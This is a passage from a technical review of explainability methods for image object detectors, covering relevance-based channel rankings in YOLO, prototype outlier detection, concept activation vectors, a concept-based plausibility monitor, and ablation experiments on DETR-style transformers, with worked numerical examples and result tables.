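A ranking might put channel 173 first, but a reader can't tell from the number what the channel represents. The usual remedy is to collect reference images, the pictures in a dataset that activate the channel most strongly, and look for what they share. Achtibat and colleagues selected these images by relevance instead of activation. Their method, relevance maximisation, computes the channel's relevance for a chosen class on every image and keeps the highest-scoring few, often eight or twelve. CRP then masks each image so that only the relevant part remains visible.

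Ranking images by activation and by relevance can lead to different names for the same channel. In a VGG-16 classifier, Achtibat and colleagues examined channels that helped to recognise a watermarked picture of a safe. The most activating images suggested that the channels stood for white strokes, but the most relevant images showed that the network used them for written characters. The same search for channel 361 turned up other classes with watermarked training images, including "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", but also pumas and spider webs, where the channel responded to whiskers and threads. Deleting the channel to stop the network relying on watermarks could therefore make it worse at recognising pumas.

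Relevance can also separate channels that look interchangeable. Four channels in another VGG-16 all responded to buttons, so an analyst who saw only the activations might have merged them into one "button" concept. For the class "remote control", two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, and one for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth channel had little relevance to either class but was highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard".

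In detectors, too, a channel's meaning depends on the class. Dreyer and colleagues found a YOLOv6 channel whose reference images show waves in the water around boats, folds in bed blankets and the feathers of birds. Labeling this channel "water" would be fair for boats but wrong for beds. The reference images for a "pedestrian" ranking should therefore come from detections of pedestrians.

The final step, naming the channels, still depends on a person's judgement. Achtibat and colleagues say they named the channels from their own reading of the examples. *LLEXICORP* (2025) uses CRP's channels, relevances and reference images to generate explanations for end users, who are unlikely to notice if a channel is misnamed at this stage.

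Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether people can use these explanations. They trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture, and asked 25 people per explanation method whether the border affected the prediction. With CRP and reference images, people recognised the border's influence in 89% of cases and correctly ruled it out in 73%. With heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a common method that combines activations and gradients, the figures were 75% and 53%. People using integrated gradients did about as well as chance but reported the highest confidence of any group. Unlike most assessors, the participants knew which artefact to look for.

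### Switching off channels in YOLOv5 and YOLOv6

A ranking is faithful if the channels at the top are the ones the detector uses. To test this, Dreyer and colleagues took a medium-sized YOLOv5 and a small YOLOv6, both trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and ranked the channels for each of 100 randomly chosen predictions. They then set the channels to zero one after another, from the top of the ranking, and recorded how far the class logit of the box fell. The score is the area between the resulting curve and the starting level, so it is high if the logit falls early and far. They also ran the test in reverse, starting with every channel at zero and restoring the top-ranked ones first. They repeated both tests in roughly twenty layers of each detector and averaged the scores.

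Dreyer and colleagues also measured the reader's workload. They sorted the channels by the size of their attribution and counted how many it took to reach 80% of the total. The table shows the results from their 2022 preprint, with YOLOv5 before the slash and YOLOv6 after it.

| Ranking by | Switching off | Restoring | Channels for 80% of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 2.39 / 1.45 | 2.78 / 1.37 | 35.1% / 22.5% |
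| LRP-γ | 2.02 / 1.34 | 2.60 / 1.72 | 41.5% / 17.8% |
| LRP-z⁺ | 1.85 / 1.20 | 2.46 / 1.65 | 53.0% / 21.9% |
| Gradient | 1.81 / 1.09 | 2.38 / 1.19 | 37.0% / 27.3% |
| Maximum activation | 1.46 / 0.83 | 2.15 / 1.15 | 68.3% / 44.4% |
| Mean activation | 1.43 / 1.00 | 2.09 / 1.35 | 54.3% / 49.2% |

In the test that switches channels off, the LRP-ε ranking scored 1.6 to 1.7 times as high as the ranking by maximum activation. Its advantage is less clear in the test that restores channels. In YOLOv6, LRP-γ did best on that test, and mean activation scored 1.35, almost the same as LRP-ε and better than the gradient. Which rule is "most faithful" depends on the test, and both tests put the detector into states that never occur in normal use.

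In a layer with 512 channels, 17.8% is 91 channels and 49.2% is 252, so LRP-γ cuts the work of reading a YOLOv6 ranking by well over half. But 91 sets of reference images for one box and one layer are still far more than an assessor could study for every detection in a test set. Most illustrations show only the top five channels, which leaves out much of the attribution.

The version Dreyer and colleagues published in 2023 has slightly different figures (2.43 and 1.42 for LRP-ε, 1.49 and 0.82 for activation) and adds Grad-CAM. In YOLOv6, Grad-CAM needed 13.8% of the channels to reach 80%, fewer than any LRP rule, but it scored only 1.11 in the switching-off test, so a shorter list of channels is not necessarily a better one. In DeepLabV3+, a segmentation network that labels every pixel, Grad-CAM beat all three LRP rules in both tests. LRP-ε's lead in the switching-off test therefore holds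 for these two YOLO models but may not carry over to another architecture.

Stability can mislead in a similar way. Dreyer and colleagues measured how much each channel's attribution varies among detections of the same class. Activation scores varied least, and LRP-ε scores varied several times as much. Some of the variation in LRP-ε is noise, but activation looks stable partly because a channel is active whether or not the detector uses it.

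### How much of the evidence lies outside the box

Because CRP can locate each channel's evidence, an analyst can measure how much of it comes from the object's surroundings. Dreyer and colleagues define a context score for this purpose. For one channel and one detection, it is the positive relevance outside the object's box divided by all of the channel's positive relevance:

C = (positive relevance outside the box) / (all positive relevance)

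If a channel's heatmap has 3 units of positive relevance on the pedestrian and 1 on the kerb, C is 0.25, the share that falls outside the pedestrian. The channel's score for a class is the average of C over several detections. For the class "person" in YOLOv6, channels with an identifiable background meaning responded to kites, horses, beaches, and surfboards in splashing water.

To check the context scores, Dreyer and colleagues replaced the background of 60 random detections with grey, a random colour or one of two kinds of noise, each at full and half strength, and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. A channel that uses the background should have a high context score and a large change in relevance. The correlation between the two was 0.80 in YOLOv5 and 0.71 in YOLOv6, averaged over three layers of each.

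Scores from activation maps reached correlations that were not much lower, at 0.71 and 0.66, but the scores themselves were far too high. They typically differed from the measured sensitivity by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for L-CRP. For example, a channel for the spotted skin of giraffes is active on every giraffe in the picture, so its activation on the rest of the herd counts as background for the one giraffe in the box.

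The check is limited because it measures changes in relevance, not in the detections themselves. It shows that L-CRP locates relevance consistently, but a channel's relevance could change a good deal while the confidence of the box stays the same. The half-hidden pedestrian poses another problem. If the box covers the whole body, it includes the part of the car that hides the leg, so evidence from the car door counts as evidence from the person. Pixel-accurate outlines, which Dreyer and colleagues used for the segmentation networks, would avoid this, but they take much more work to label than boxes.

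### Frisbees, dogs and surfboards

The most direct evidence comes from cases where Dreyer and colleagues changed the image or the network and observed the effect on detections. They noticed that YOLOv6 relied on dog features to detect frisbees. When they removed the dog from one photograph and filled the gap with background, the detector no longer detected the frisbee, which was still in the picture.

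They also left the dogs in the images and switched off the dog channels. This lowered the frisbee logit by about 6%. Switching off the same channels made no significant difference in frisbee images without a dog, so the channels carry information about dogs.

The two results differ greatly in size. A logit of 2.0 that falls by 6% becomes 1.88, and the confidence drops from 0.88 to 0.87, enough to lose a detection only if it was already at the threshold. Either the frisbee in the edited photograph was borderline, or the dog influenced the detector through many more channels than Dreyer and colleagues switched off. Filling in the gap may also have disturbed the image around the frisbee. The experiment shows that the detector depends on dogs, but the channel ranking accounts for only a small part of that dependence.

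The result was clearer for surfboards and people. Switching off person channels reduced the surfboard score more than switching off surfboard channels reduced the person score. In some photographs, zeroing three of a layer's 512 channels made YOLOv6 miss the surfboard. Dreyer and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the training data, in which 97% of the images with a surfboard also contain a person, while 5% of those with a person contain a surfboard. The detector therefore had little chance to learn what a surfboard looks like without a person in the image.

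The same counts are easy to make for a road dataset before computing any relevances. If nearly all the wheelchairs in it appear on pavements, the detector may depend on the pavement and miss a wheelchair user in the middle of the road. L-CRP could then help to find out whether the detector does depend on the pavement, which the counts alone can't show because a detector can ignore a context that is always present.

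### Prototypes: comparing a detection with the usual ones

All of this still requires someone to study each detection. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) propose automating part of the comparison with Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), a method they developed for image classifiers. PCX describes how a network usually recognises a class and flags predictions that depart from that pattern.

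PCX first computes the relevance of every channel in a layer for each training image of a class. For a layer with 512 channels, each image becomes a list of 512 numbers, its relevance vector. PCX then looks for clusters among the vectors by fitting a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions:

p(ν) = λ₁N(ν; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + λₘN(ν; μₘ, Σₘ)

Here ν is a relevance vector, μ is the centre of a cluster, Σ (the covariance matrix) describes the cluster's spread in every direction, and λ is the cluster's share of the images. Each centre is a prototype, a typical way of recognising the class. Because a centre is an average and not a real image, PCX displays the training image closest to it.

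A new prediction is marked as an outlier if its likelihood under this mixture is low, and the difference ν − μ shows which channels are responsible. Suppose the relevance of a window channel averages 0.60 for white cars, and a new detection has 0.95. The difference of 0.35 is highly suspicious if the channel normally varies by 0.05, but unremarkable if it normally varies by 0.30. In one example from the paper, an image of a flamingo has more relevance on water than the prototype and less on the colour red.

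This comparison can reveal missing evidence, which a simple ranking cannot. A leg channel with zero relevance shows up as a large negative difference, because that channel is usually relevant for pedestrians.

Relevance again worked better than activation. Dreyer and colleagues tested how well the mixtures detected images from other, closely related animal classes, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Three classifiers scored between 71 and 83 with LRP-ε, and between 54 and 58 with maximum activation.

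A prototype describes what is usual for the network, which may be a mistake it makes regularly. For the ImageNet class "carton", the most characteristic feature was a grey Chinese watermark that covered many of the training pictures, so a carton with that watermark counts as ordinary. PCX also failed to flag a blurred picture of a room that a classifier had labelled "Windsor tie", because many training images of ties were blurred and the network had learned to use blur as evidence for a tie. Someone has to inspect the prototypes before a match with one can be treated as support for a prediction.

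### Car detection in a flood

Heydari, Said and colleagues were the first to apply PCX to a detector, in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026). They used YOLOv6s6, a larger version of YOLOv6 with 41 million parameters, to find cars in drone pictures of a flood in Germany's Ahr valley.

The detector was not very good. It was trained first on other drone footage and then on 435 images of the flood, and its average precision for cars was 0.425 at 50% overlap. This measure runs from 0 to 1, and both missed cars and false alarms lower it. The average across cars and people was only 0.255, so Heydari and colleagues limited their analysis to cars.

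They first repeated the switching-off and restoring tests on 100 samples. LRP-ε, the gradient and Grad-CAM did best, while activation was only slightly better than a random order. This agrees with the earlier YOLO results, even though the detector was new and the images were of a very different kind.

They then fitted a four-cluster mixture model to the relevance vectors of the cars in the training images. The prototypes correspond to white passenger cars, dark passenger cars, red ambulances, and blurry cars of various kinds. The cars had no colour labels, so the clusters reflect differences the detector had learned.

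Heydari and colleagues computed the prototypes in the stem, the first layer of the network, where each channel responds to patches only a few pixels wide. Such channels can respond to brightness, colour and edges, so the clusters unsurprisingly sort cars by colour. The reference images for the concept they named "white vehicle side windows" may well show side windows, but a channel this early can hardly represent a window as such. A deeper layer might have produced clusters based on shape or viewing angle.

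The blurry cluster contains 11% of the training samples. Heydari and colleagues found a cosine similarity of −0.98 between its centre and the average over all cars, which means the two vectors point in almost opposite directions. They take this as a sign of poor data quality and suggest warning the user whenever a new detection falls into this cluster.

The warning makes sense, but negative logits could also produce such a value. If the detector gives blurry cars a confidence below 0.5, LRP distributes a negative logit, and under the z⁺ rule every channel's relevance changes sign. A blurry car could then rely on the same channels as a sharp one and still have a similarity close to −1. The cluster would then add little information beyond the low confidence score. Checking the logits of the cars in the cluster would show which explanation is correct.

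In one false alarm from the study, the detector marked a roof window as a white car. PCX compared the detection with the nearest prototype, found far too much relevance on the channel for white side windows, and labelled the detection an outlier. With this explanation, a developer could add pictures of roof windows to the training data.

This is a single example, and Heydari and colleagues call their work a pilot study. An operator would need to know how many false alarms PCX catches and how many real cars it flags by mistake. The number of mistaken flags could be high when there are few training images, because the mixture has to estimate each cluster's covariance matrix from them. In a layer with 64 channels, each matrix has 2,080 separate entries, and Dreyer and colleagues warn that the estimates become unstable with few samples. The analyst also chooses the number of clusters, and with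 three instead of four, the blurry cars might have been grouped with the ordinary ones.

For a pedestrian detector, the main gap in PCX is that it cannot flag missed pedestrians. PCX examines the boxes that a detector returns, so it can flag a roof window that was detected as a car. A missed pedestrian has no box, and therefore no relevance vector to compare with the prototypes.

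## Starting from human concepts: concept vectors in driving detectors

An analyst who ranks YOLO channels starts from what the network has learned and names the channels afterwards, but safety requirements start from human concepts. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods*, gives the example "eyes usually belong to an obstacle", because eyes normally belong to a person or an animal that the car must not hit. Driving detectors have no output for eyes, so nobody can check this rule from their outputs alone. Schwalbe, Mikriukov, Motzkus and colleagues, many of them at the car supplier Continental, therefore choose a concept such as "leg" first, then test whether the detector represents it and whether the detector uses it.

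### Learning a direction for "leg"

The analyst has to learn from examples how a layer encodes "leg". Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used segmentation masks, which mark the pixels where a concept appears. They turn each channel's feature map A_k into ones and zeros, with a one wherever the activation is above T_k, the threshold for the channel's highest 0.5%. They then give each channel a weight w_k and add up the maps:

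M(x; w) = σ(Σ_k w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k])

Training adjusts the weights until M matches the labelled mask, and the final list of weights is the concept vector. Legs fill only a small part of most images, so training counts leg pixels more heavily than background pixels.

Fong and Vedaldi tested this on image classifiers, mainly AlexNet, with 682 concepts from Broden, a dataset with masks for objects, parts, materials and colours. On average, combinations of channels outlined the concepts better than the best single channel did. Accuracy peaked at about 8 channels for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. A vector for "leg" may therefore need several channels, but not a whole layer.

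*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which needs no masks. The analyst collects images that show the concept and random images for comparison, then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations that the two sets produce in one layer. The concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

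Suppose a layer has only two channels. An image of a leg gives the activations (5, 4), and an image without one gives (1, 1). The boundary with the widest margin runs halfway between these points. The direction perpendicular to it is (4, 3), or (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1. The classifier computes 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ and outputs "leg" if the result is above 3.9. A new image with activations (4, 2) scores 4.4, so the classifier labels it "leg".

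If the two sets of images differ in more than the concept, the vector also reflects the other differences. Kim and colleagues learned a vector for "CEO" and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, which the researchers relate to the suits and ties a CEO may wear.

### From a direction to a sensitivity

A detector can represent legs without using them to recognise pedestrians. TCAV tests for use by asking how the output would change if the activations moved a little in the concept's direction. For a class logit h and a concept vector v of length 1, the sensitivity is

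S = ∇h · v,

where the gradient ∇h lists how strongly the logit reacts to each channel. Suppose the gradient for the half-hidden pedestrian is (0.5, −0.2). The sensitivity is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 0.28, so a step of 0.1 towards "leg" raises the logit by about 0.028. For another pedestrian with a gradient of (0.1, −0.4), the sensitivity is −0.16, and more leg evidence would lower the logit.

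The TCAV score is the share of a class's images with a positive sensitivity to the concept. If the sensitivity to "leg" is positive for 80 of 100 pedestrians, the score is 0.8, regardless of how large the effects are. Even a random set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically train the concept's vector 500 times, with different random images each time, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

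Unlike a ranking by contribution, sensitivity can reveal missing evidence. If the car hides both legs, the gradient can still show that leg evidence would have raised the score. But the gradient only describes the effect of small changes, so the analyst can't use it to determine whether a fully visible leg would have been enough for a detection.

### Fitting the method to detectors

Schwalbe adapted Net2Vec to detectors by changing its preprocessing, model and training so that it could handle large networks, high-resolution images and small parts such as eyes. One application checks whether a detector's representation of a body part stays the same when the person's size changes. Another uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value between 0 and 1, to check rules like the one about eyes. If the concept vector indicates an eye but the detector reports no obstacle there, the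 rule gets a low truth value. In Schwalbe's experiments, low values exposed a substantial number of detector errors. The dissertation also shows where these checks would fit in a template for a safety argument.

*Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) adapts TCAV to compute a separate sensitivity for each box from that box's class logit. For a missed object, the user draws the box that the detector should have returned. The method then finds the unfiltered candidate boxes that overlap it most and computes their sensitivities. An analyst can therefore examine a missed pedestrian, which isn't possible with prototypes.

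The size of detector layers is another problem. A layer with 512 channels on a 20 × 20 grid has 204,800 activations, and the original TCAV learns a weight for each. Mikriukov and colleagues also tried averaging over the grid, which leaves 512 weights but loses the information about where the concept appears, and averaging over the channels, which leaves 400 weights but loses the information about which channels respond.

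### Do repeated runs find the same vector?

If two training runs produce different vectors for "leg", they may give an assessor different answers about the same detector. Mikriukov and colleagues measured this by training each vector 15 times with different starting conditions. They define stability as

stability = (mean F1 score) × (mean cosine similarity).

The F1 score measures how well the vectors separate the concept from the other concepts in the test. The cosine similarity compares pairs of vectors from different runs, and is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The product of the two scores is high only if the vectors separate the concepts well and point in similar directions across runs.

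They tested ten layers in each of three detectors trained on COCO, with the concepts "legs", "head" and "torso". To make the test images, they pasted one to five patches showing a concept onto random noise. Each run used 80 images per concept for training and 20 for checking. The table shows the highest stability found in any layer.

| Detector | One weight per channel | One weight per location | One weight for each channel at each location |
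|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 0.915 | 0.399 | 0.626 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.882 | 0.548 | 0.647 |
| SSD | 0.909 | 0.567 | 0.712 |

Vectors with one weight per channel were clearly the most stable. Those with one weight per location separated the concepts poorly, which supports the idea that the information lies in combinations of channels. The largest vectors often separated the concepts well but varied between runs. In the YOLOv5s layer where they did best, their mean cosine similarity was 0.707, equivalent to a 45-degree angle between two vectors for the same concept. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that 80 examples are too few for so many weights.

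Three image classifiers, tested with "stripes", "zigzags" and "dots", reached similar best values of 0.876 to 0.900. More training examples helped, though 80 were usually only slightly better than 40 or 60. The study recommends at least 40 to 60 examples per concept in one passage and at least 60 in its conclusion.

Street images would be a harder test, because the "legs" vectors only had to separate legs from heads and torsos on random noise, not from lamp posts or bicycle frames. Mikriukov and colleagues had also taken the patches from patterns they found in YOLOv5s, including in the layer that then scored 0.915. This probably made little difference, since the other two detectors did almost as well with the same patches. But stability alone can't show that a vector represents legs. If everyone in the training patches wears jeans, all 15 runs may produce vectors that represent denim.

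The study also tested attribution stability, or whether small changes to the image alter a concept's sensitivity. Mikriukov and colleagues compared the ordinary gradient with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image. For YOLOv5s, they compared 2,136 sensitivities per layer, covering 712 boxes and three concepts. With the largest vectors, the two sensitivities had the same sign in 91% of cases in the fifth layer and 99% in the tenth. Their values differed by an average of 27% to 31% in the first six layers and 11% to 16% in the last four.

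Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that unstable gradients do little harm, and recommend smoothing only for early layers because it takes more than 50 times as much computation. This is reasonable for averages over many boxes. But in the fifth layer, smoothing changed the sign of 183 of the 2,136 sensitivities. An accident investigator with a single detection to explain would have to compute its sensitivity with and without smoothing to find out whether the sign changes.

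### One vector per object: cars, buses and trucks

If a detector represents near and distant trucks differently, a single vector for "truck" will describe neither well. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *GCPV*, therefore learn a separate vector for every labelled object. For one object, a guided concept projection vector (GCPV) is the list of channel weights v that minimises

MAE(σ(P), c) + (1/C) · (‖v‖₁ + ‖v‖₂).

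P is the weighted sum of the channels' feature maps, enlarged to the size of the image, and c is the object's mask. MAE is the mean absolute error between P and c over all pixels. The second term penalises large weights, and C is the number of channels. The analyst can also join an object's vectors from several layers into one longer vector.

The next step is to cluster the vectors. The algorithm starts with every vector in its own cluster and keeps merging the two clusters whose union adds the least variance. The average of a cluster then stands for a variant of the concept, such as "distant truck". When the vectors come from several classes, purity measures how cleanly the clusters separate them:

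purity = (1/N) · Σ (number of objects from the most common class in each cluster)

N is the total number of objects. A cluster with seven trucks and three cars, for example, adds 7 to the sum.

Ideally, cars, buses and trucks would form three clusters with a purity of 1. Mikriukov and colleagues found 18 clusters with a purity of 0.77, so 23% of the objects were in a cluster where another class was the most common. They traced the confusion to COCO's training labels, which include pickups and vans in the "truck" category. They suggest splitting the category.

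This helps developers because it points to a specific change in the data. But a GCPV describes which channels can outline an object, and the detector may rely on other channels when classifying an object as a "truck" or a "bus". Retraining with separate labels for pickups and vans would show whether the broad category causes the wrong predictions.

In later work, Mikriukov and colleagues called the vectors local concept embeddings and applied them to six networks, including YOLOv5s and the transformer detector DETR. They found that the vectors for cars fell into groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. The vectors also depend on the background, because the features that distinguish a cat from a sofa differ from those that distinguish it from a dog. For the half-hidden pedestrian, the vector would describe what separates the visible body from the car.

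The later method can miss small objects because it shrinks each mask to a 100 × 100 grid to save computation, which can make a very small mask vanish. In one YOLOv5s layer, it found no usable vector for 22% of the objects, and in seven other layers, it failed for 0.4% to 5.3%. Because distant pedestrians appear small, they are among the objects most likely to be missing from such an analysis.

### Testing one detection for one concept

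Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, combine concept vectors with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They propagate relevance from the class score of a chosen box back to the layer where they learned the concept vector. There they project it onto the vector,

R_concept = R · v,

and propagate only this part further, down to the pixels. The heatmap then shows where the detection drew on the concept. The analyst can also start from all objects of a class, or from every positive output for the image.

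Suppose the two channels from the earlier example have relevances of 0.5 and 0.3. Projecting them onto the leg vector (0.8, 0.6) gives 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58. Concept Relevance Propagation keeps one channel and sets the others to zero, which is like projecting onto the vector (1, 0) and gives 0.5.

Projected relevances no longer add up to the output score. If "shoe" has the vector (0.6, 0.8), its projected relevance is 0.54. Because the vectors overlap, the relevances of the two concepts then sum to 1.12, although the layer's total is only 0.8. Motzkus and colleagues accept this because they use the projection to filter out everything unrelated to the concept. An assessor should therefore not read the results for a list of concepts as a breakdown of the score.

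Motzkus and colleagues applied the method to an SSD and a Faster R-CNN, both trained on COCO, with concepts from Broden. To check the heatmaps, they measured how much of the positive relevance for "eye", "ear", "wheel" or "plant" lay inside the labelled area. In the most suitable layer of the SSD, Net2Vec vectors did best for most concepts. For TCAV vectors, high classification accuracy in training did not predict a well-placed heatmap. Apparently, a vector can separate the training images using features that only accompany the concept.

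They also tried PatCAV, whose concept vector points from the average activation without the concept to the average with it. Its heatmaps were more scattered and often covered other parts of the object and the background. Yet the detection's class score fell especially sharply when they deleted pixels in the order of relevance PatCAV gave. Motzkus and colleagues suspect that its heatmaps include more of the context the detector uses. A large drop is therefore good evidence that the pixels matter to the detection, but not that they show the concept.

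Their example most relevant to safety is the class "person". In individual images, the heatmaps for detected people showed positive relevance on a surfboard, skis and a stop sign, none of which a detector needs to recognise a person. But these are only heatmaps, and only for selected images. Removing the stop sign from the photograph, as Dreyer and colleagues did with the dog, would show whether the confidence score for the person depends on it.

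Motzkus and colleagues also doubt that a single vector can capture a whole concept. When they sorted images by how much the detector used "wheel", those with similar values showed wheels of similar size and orientation on similar kinds of vehicle. The vectors seemed to represent particular views of wheels. The detector might therefore use a pedestrian's legs but still have a low value for "leg" because the legs are at an unusual angle.

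### An independent check on person detections

The same body-part concepts can be used to check a detector while it runs. In *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues built a monitor around a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts named concepts and then chooses a class from those predictions alone. The monitor crops each detected box from the image and applies a filter that keeps edges and removes colour. A small network then scores ten concepts: head, arm, torso, leg and hand for people, and wheel, window, headlight, door and licence plate for cars. A second network predicts the class from these scores. If the detector returned "person" and the second network does not, the monitor raises an alarm.

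The filter made the monitor much better at recognising people in simulated fog and snow. Its accuracy in fog was 84.7% with the filter and 34.6% without it, and in snow 65.4% and 35.3%. On clean Broden images, the monitor was slightly less accurate with the filter (87.4%) than without it (89.3%).

Keser and colleagues first tried to catch hallucinated objects, meaning boxes that don't overlap any labelled object of their class. They used YOLOv5 on COCO and did not retrain the monitor. For people, the monitor found only 4% of about 3,000 such boxes, and 20% of its alarms were correct. But when they inspected more than 50 of the boxes it had missed, most had missing or inaccurate labels. The detector had often been right, so the monitor's true recall remains unknown.

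They then tested SqueezeDet, a detector trained on the KITTI street scenes, and counted badly placed boxes as errors too. Before fine-tuning, the monitor caught 1% of the wrong pedestrian boxes. After fine-tuning on SqueezeDet's own boxes, labelled as right or wrong, it caught 95%, with a precision of 0.72. For cars, it caught 56% with a precision of 0.81.

With these figures, the monitor would raise about 132 alarms for every 100 wrong pedestrian boxes, 95 on wrong boxes and 37 on correct ones. If the car discarded every box with an alarm, it would lose 37 correctly detected pedestrians. Using the alarm to trigger a second check would be safer. Half-hidden pedestrians are especially hard for the monitor, because a crop showing half a body may be a correct box around someone behind a car or a badly placed box around someone in full view. Keser and colleagues suggest adding a small margin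 to the crop to show more of the surroundings.

The fine-tuning labels marked boxes as right or wrong but did not identify heads or legs, so the meaning of the monitor's "leg" score may have changed during training. Keser and colleagues report concept accuracies of 90% to 95% on Broden. An assessor who wants to rely on the named concepts would need to measure their accuracy again on KITTI after fine-tuning.

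Even an accurate monitor can't explain the detector, because the monitor uses its own weights and evidence. Like the prototype method, it can't flag missed pedestrians, a problem Keser and colleagues leave to future work.

### Concepts nobody listed

An assessor can read a result about "leg" or "wheelchair" without guessing what channel 173 stands for, and can compare it directly with a written requirement. But at 60 examples per concept, a list of 50 concepts requires 3,000 labelled examples, and Net2Vec also needs a mask for each example. The results are also limited to the concepts on the list, so if nobody thinks of crutches, no vector for them exists. Kim and colleagues concede that an interpretation "will unavoidably not cover all possible human concepts".

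Mikriukov and colleagues address both problems by combining supervised and unsupervised analysis. Their framework first searches the detector's activations for recurring patterns and cuts out the image patches that cause them. A person names the meaningful patches and adds them to a pool of labelled concepts. TCAV then learns a vector for each concept, and the pool can be reused for other detectors. This procedure produced the "legs", "head" and "torso" patches in the stability study, so nobody had to outline those body parts by hand.

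The search can find a pattern that nobody had thought of, but someone still has to recognise it and keep it. In the stability study, Mikriukov and colleagues inspected 30 patterns and selected the three that matched the body parts they wanted to test. They searched only in boxes of at least 20,000 pixels (roughly 140 × 140) around people, which excludes distant pedestrians.

Finding more patterns can also make explanations harder to understand. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) discusses an unsupervised method whose concepts account more fully for a classifier's decisions, but whose explanations can confuse people.

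Unsupervised analysis can't find a concept that the detector has never learned, so the analyst will only know to look for crutches if a person has listed them. Failing to find a crutch vector is a warning sign that the detector may not represent crutches. But the analyst may also have chosen the wrong layer or too few examples, or the detector may represent crutches in several ways that no single direction captures. The analyst should therefore try other layers, more examples and separate vectors for individual objects before reporting that the detector doesn't represent crutches.

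## Removing parts of transformer detectors and testing learned features

In a convolutional detector such as YOLO, each channel is a map, so an analyst can see where in the image it is active. DETR (detection transformer) and its successors also start with a convolutional network, but then mix information from across the image. Mikriukov and colleagues could still learn concept vectors in DETR, because this requires only a layer's activations and some labelled examples. Ranking single units is harder because it is less clear what counts as a unit.

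### What could count as a unit

DETR's convolutional backbone turns a 640 × 640 street image into a 20 × 20 grid. Each of the 400 cells becomes a token, a list of 256 numbers. The encoder's six self-attention blocks update every token with a weighted mix of all the tokens.

For every image, the decoder starts from the same 100 object queries, which are lists of numbers the network learned in training. Self-attention passes information between the queries, and cross-attention adds information from the image tokens. Each query then produces either one box with class scores or a "no object" prediction.

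Xiang, Li and Dai (2026), in *EIVE*, write the cross-attention step as

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), H = AV

Q contains the queries, K and V are two different projections of the image tokens, and d is a scaling constant. The softmax function converts the match between a query and each token into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the query for the half-hidden pedestrian has a scaled match of 2 with a token on the visible leg, 1 with a token on the car door and 0 with a token on the road. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so two thirds of the information passed to the query comes from the leg token.

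The closest equivalent to a channel is one of the 256 numbers in a token. But after the encoder has mixed the tokens, the token on the car door may carry information about the leg next to it. A larger candidate is an attention head, which handles 32 of the 256 numbers. An object query is a poor candidate because it stands for a possible object, not a visual feature. Relevance propagation also needs extra rules here because attention weights change with every image, unlike fixed convolution weights.

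Xiang and colleagues use the queries to explain single detections. Their method, EIVE, finds the query whose box and class best match the chosen object, follows it through the six decoder layers, and merges its cross-attention weights into one heatmap. This takes 0.04 to 0.08 seconds per object on COCO, while D-RISE, which reruns the detector on 2,000 masked images, takes 18 to 56 seconds. For DETR, 77% of EIVE's heatmap lay inside the object's true box, compared with 26% of the heatmap from ODAM, a gradient-based method.

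These figures cover only objects that the detector found and labelled correctly. Xiang and colleagues also looked at a few errors. In one, a query's box fit almost perfectly around a person but was labelled "bed", and the query's attention was spread over a quilt and a pillow.

EIVE shows where a query's evidence came from, but not which feature the query used there. A large attention weight also does not prove that the evidence affected the output, because later layers may not use it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) therefore treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses to test by changing the network.

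### Random damage to three detectors

In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) removed parts of the original DETR, Deformable DETR and DINO, all trained on COCO. Deformable DETR works at several resolutions, and each of its attention heads samples a few points instead of the whole image. DINO computes starting positions for its queries from the image, and a training rule called "look forward twice" links its neighbouring decoder blocks.

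The researchers damaged the query embeddings (the learned numbers that define the queries) and the matrices that compute Q, K and V in encoder self-attention, decoder self-attention and decoder cross-attention. They set a random 5%, 15%, 30% or 50% of a component's weights to zero and repeated this 100 times at each level. A German research programme on rail freight funded the work, but the test images were everyday photographs from COCO.

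They measured the quality of the boxes with generalised intersection over union (gIoU):

gIoU = IoU − (empty area in the enclosing box) / (area of the enclosing box)

The enclosing box is the smallest one that contains both the predicted and the true box. If the two boxes are 40 pixels wide and equally high, with a 40-pixel gap between them, their IoU is 0. The enclosing box is 120 pixels wide and one third empty, so the gIoU is −0.33. A wider gap would lower the gIoU further, but the IoU would stay at 0.

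Hütten and colleagues measured classification with the F1 score, which they calculated after dropping unmatched detections. It therefore mainly reflects whether matched boxes have the right class, not how many false alarms the detector raises. The undamaged detectors had similar F1 scores of about 85%, but their gIoU was 70.4% for DETR, 74.0% for Deformable DETR and 81.3% for DINO. The table shows how the scores changed, in percentage points where Hütten and colleagues reported a number.

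| Damaged component | DETR, 50% removed | Deformable DETR | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | gIoU −39, F1 −29 | About half of DETR's loss | Minor loss |
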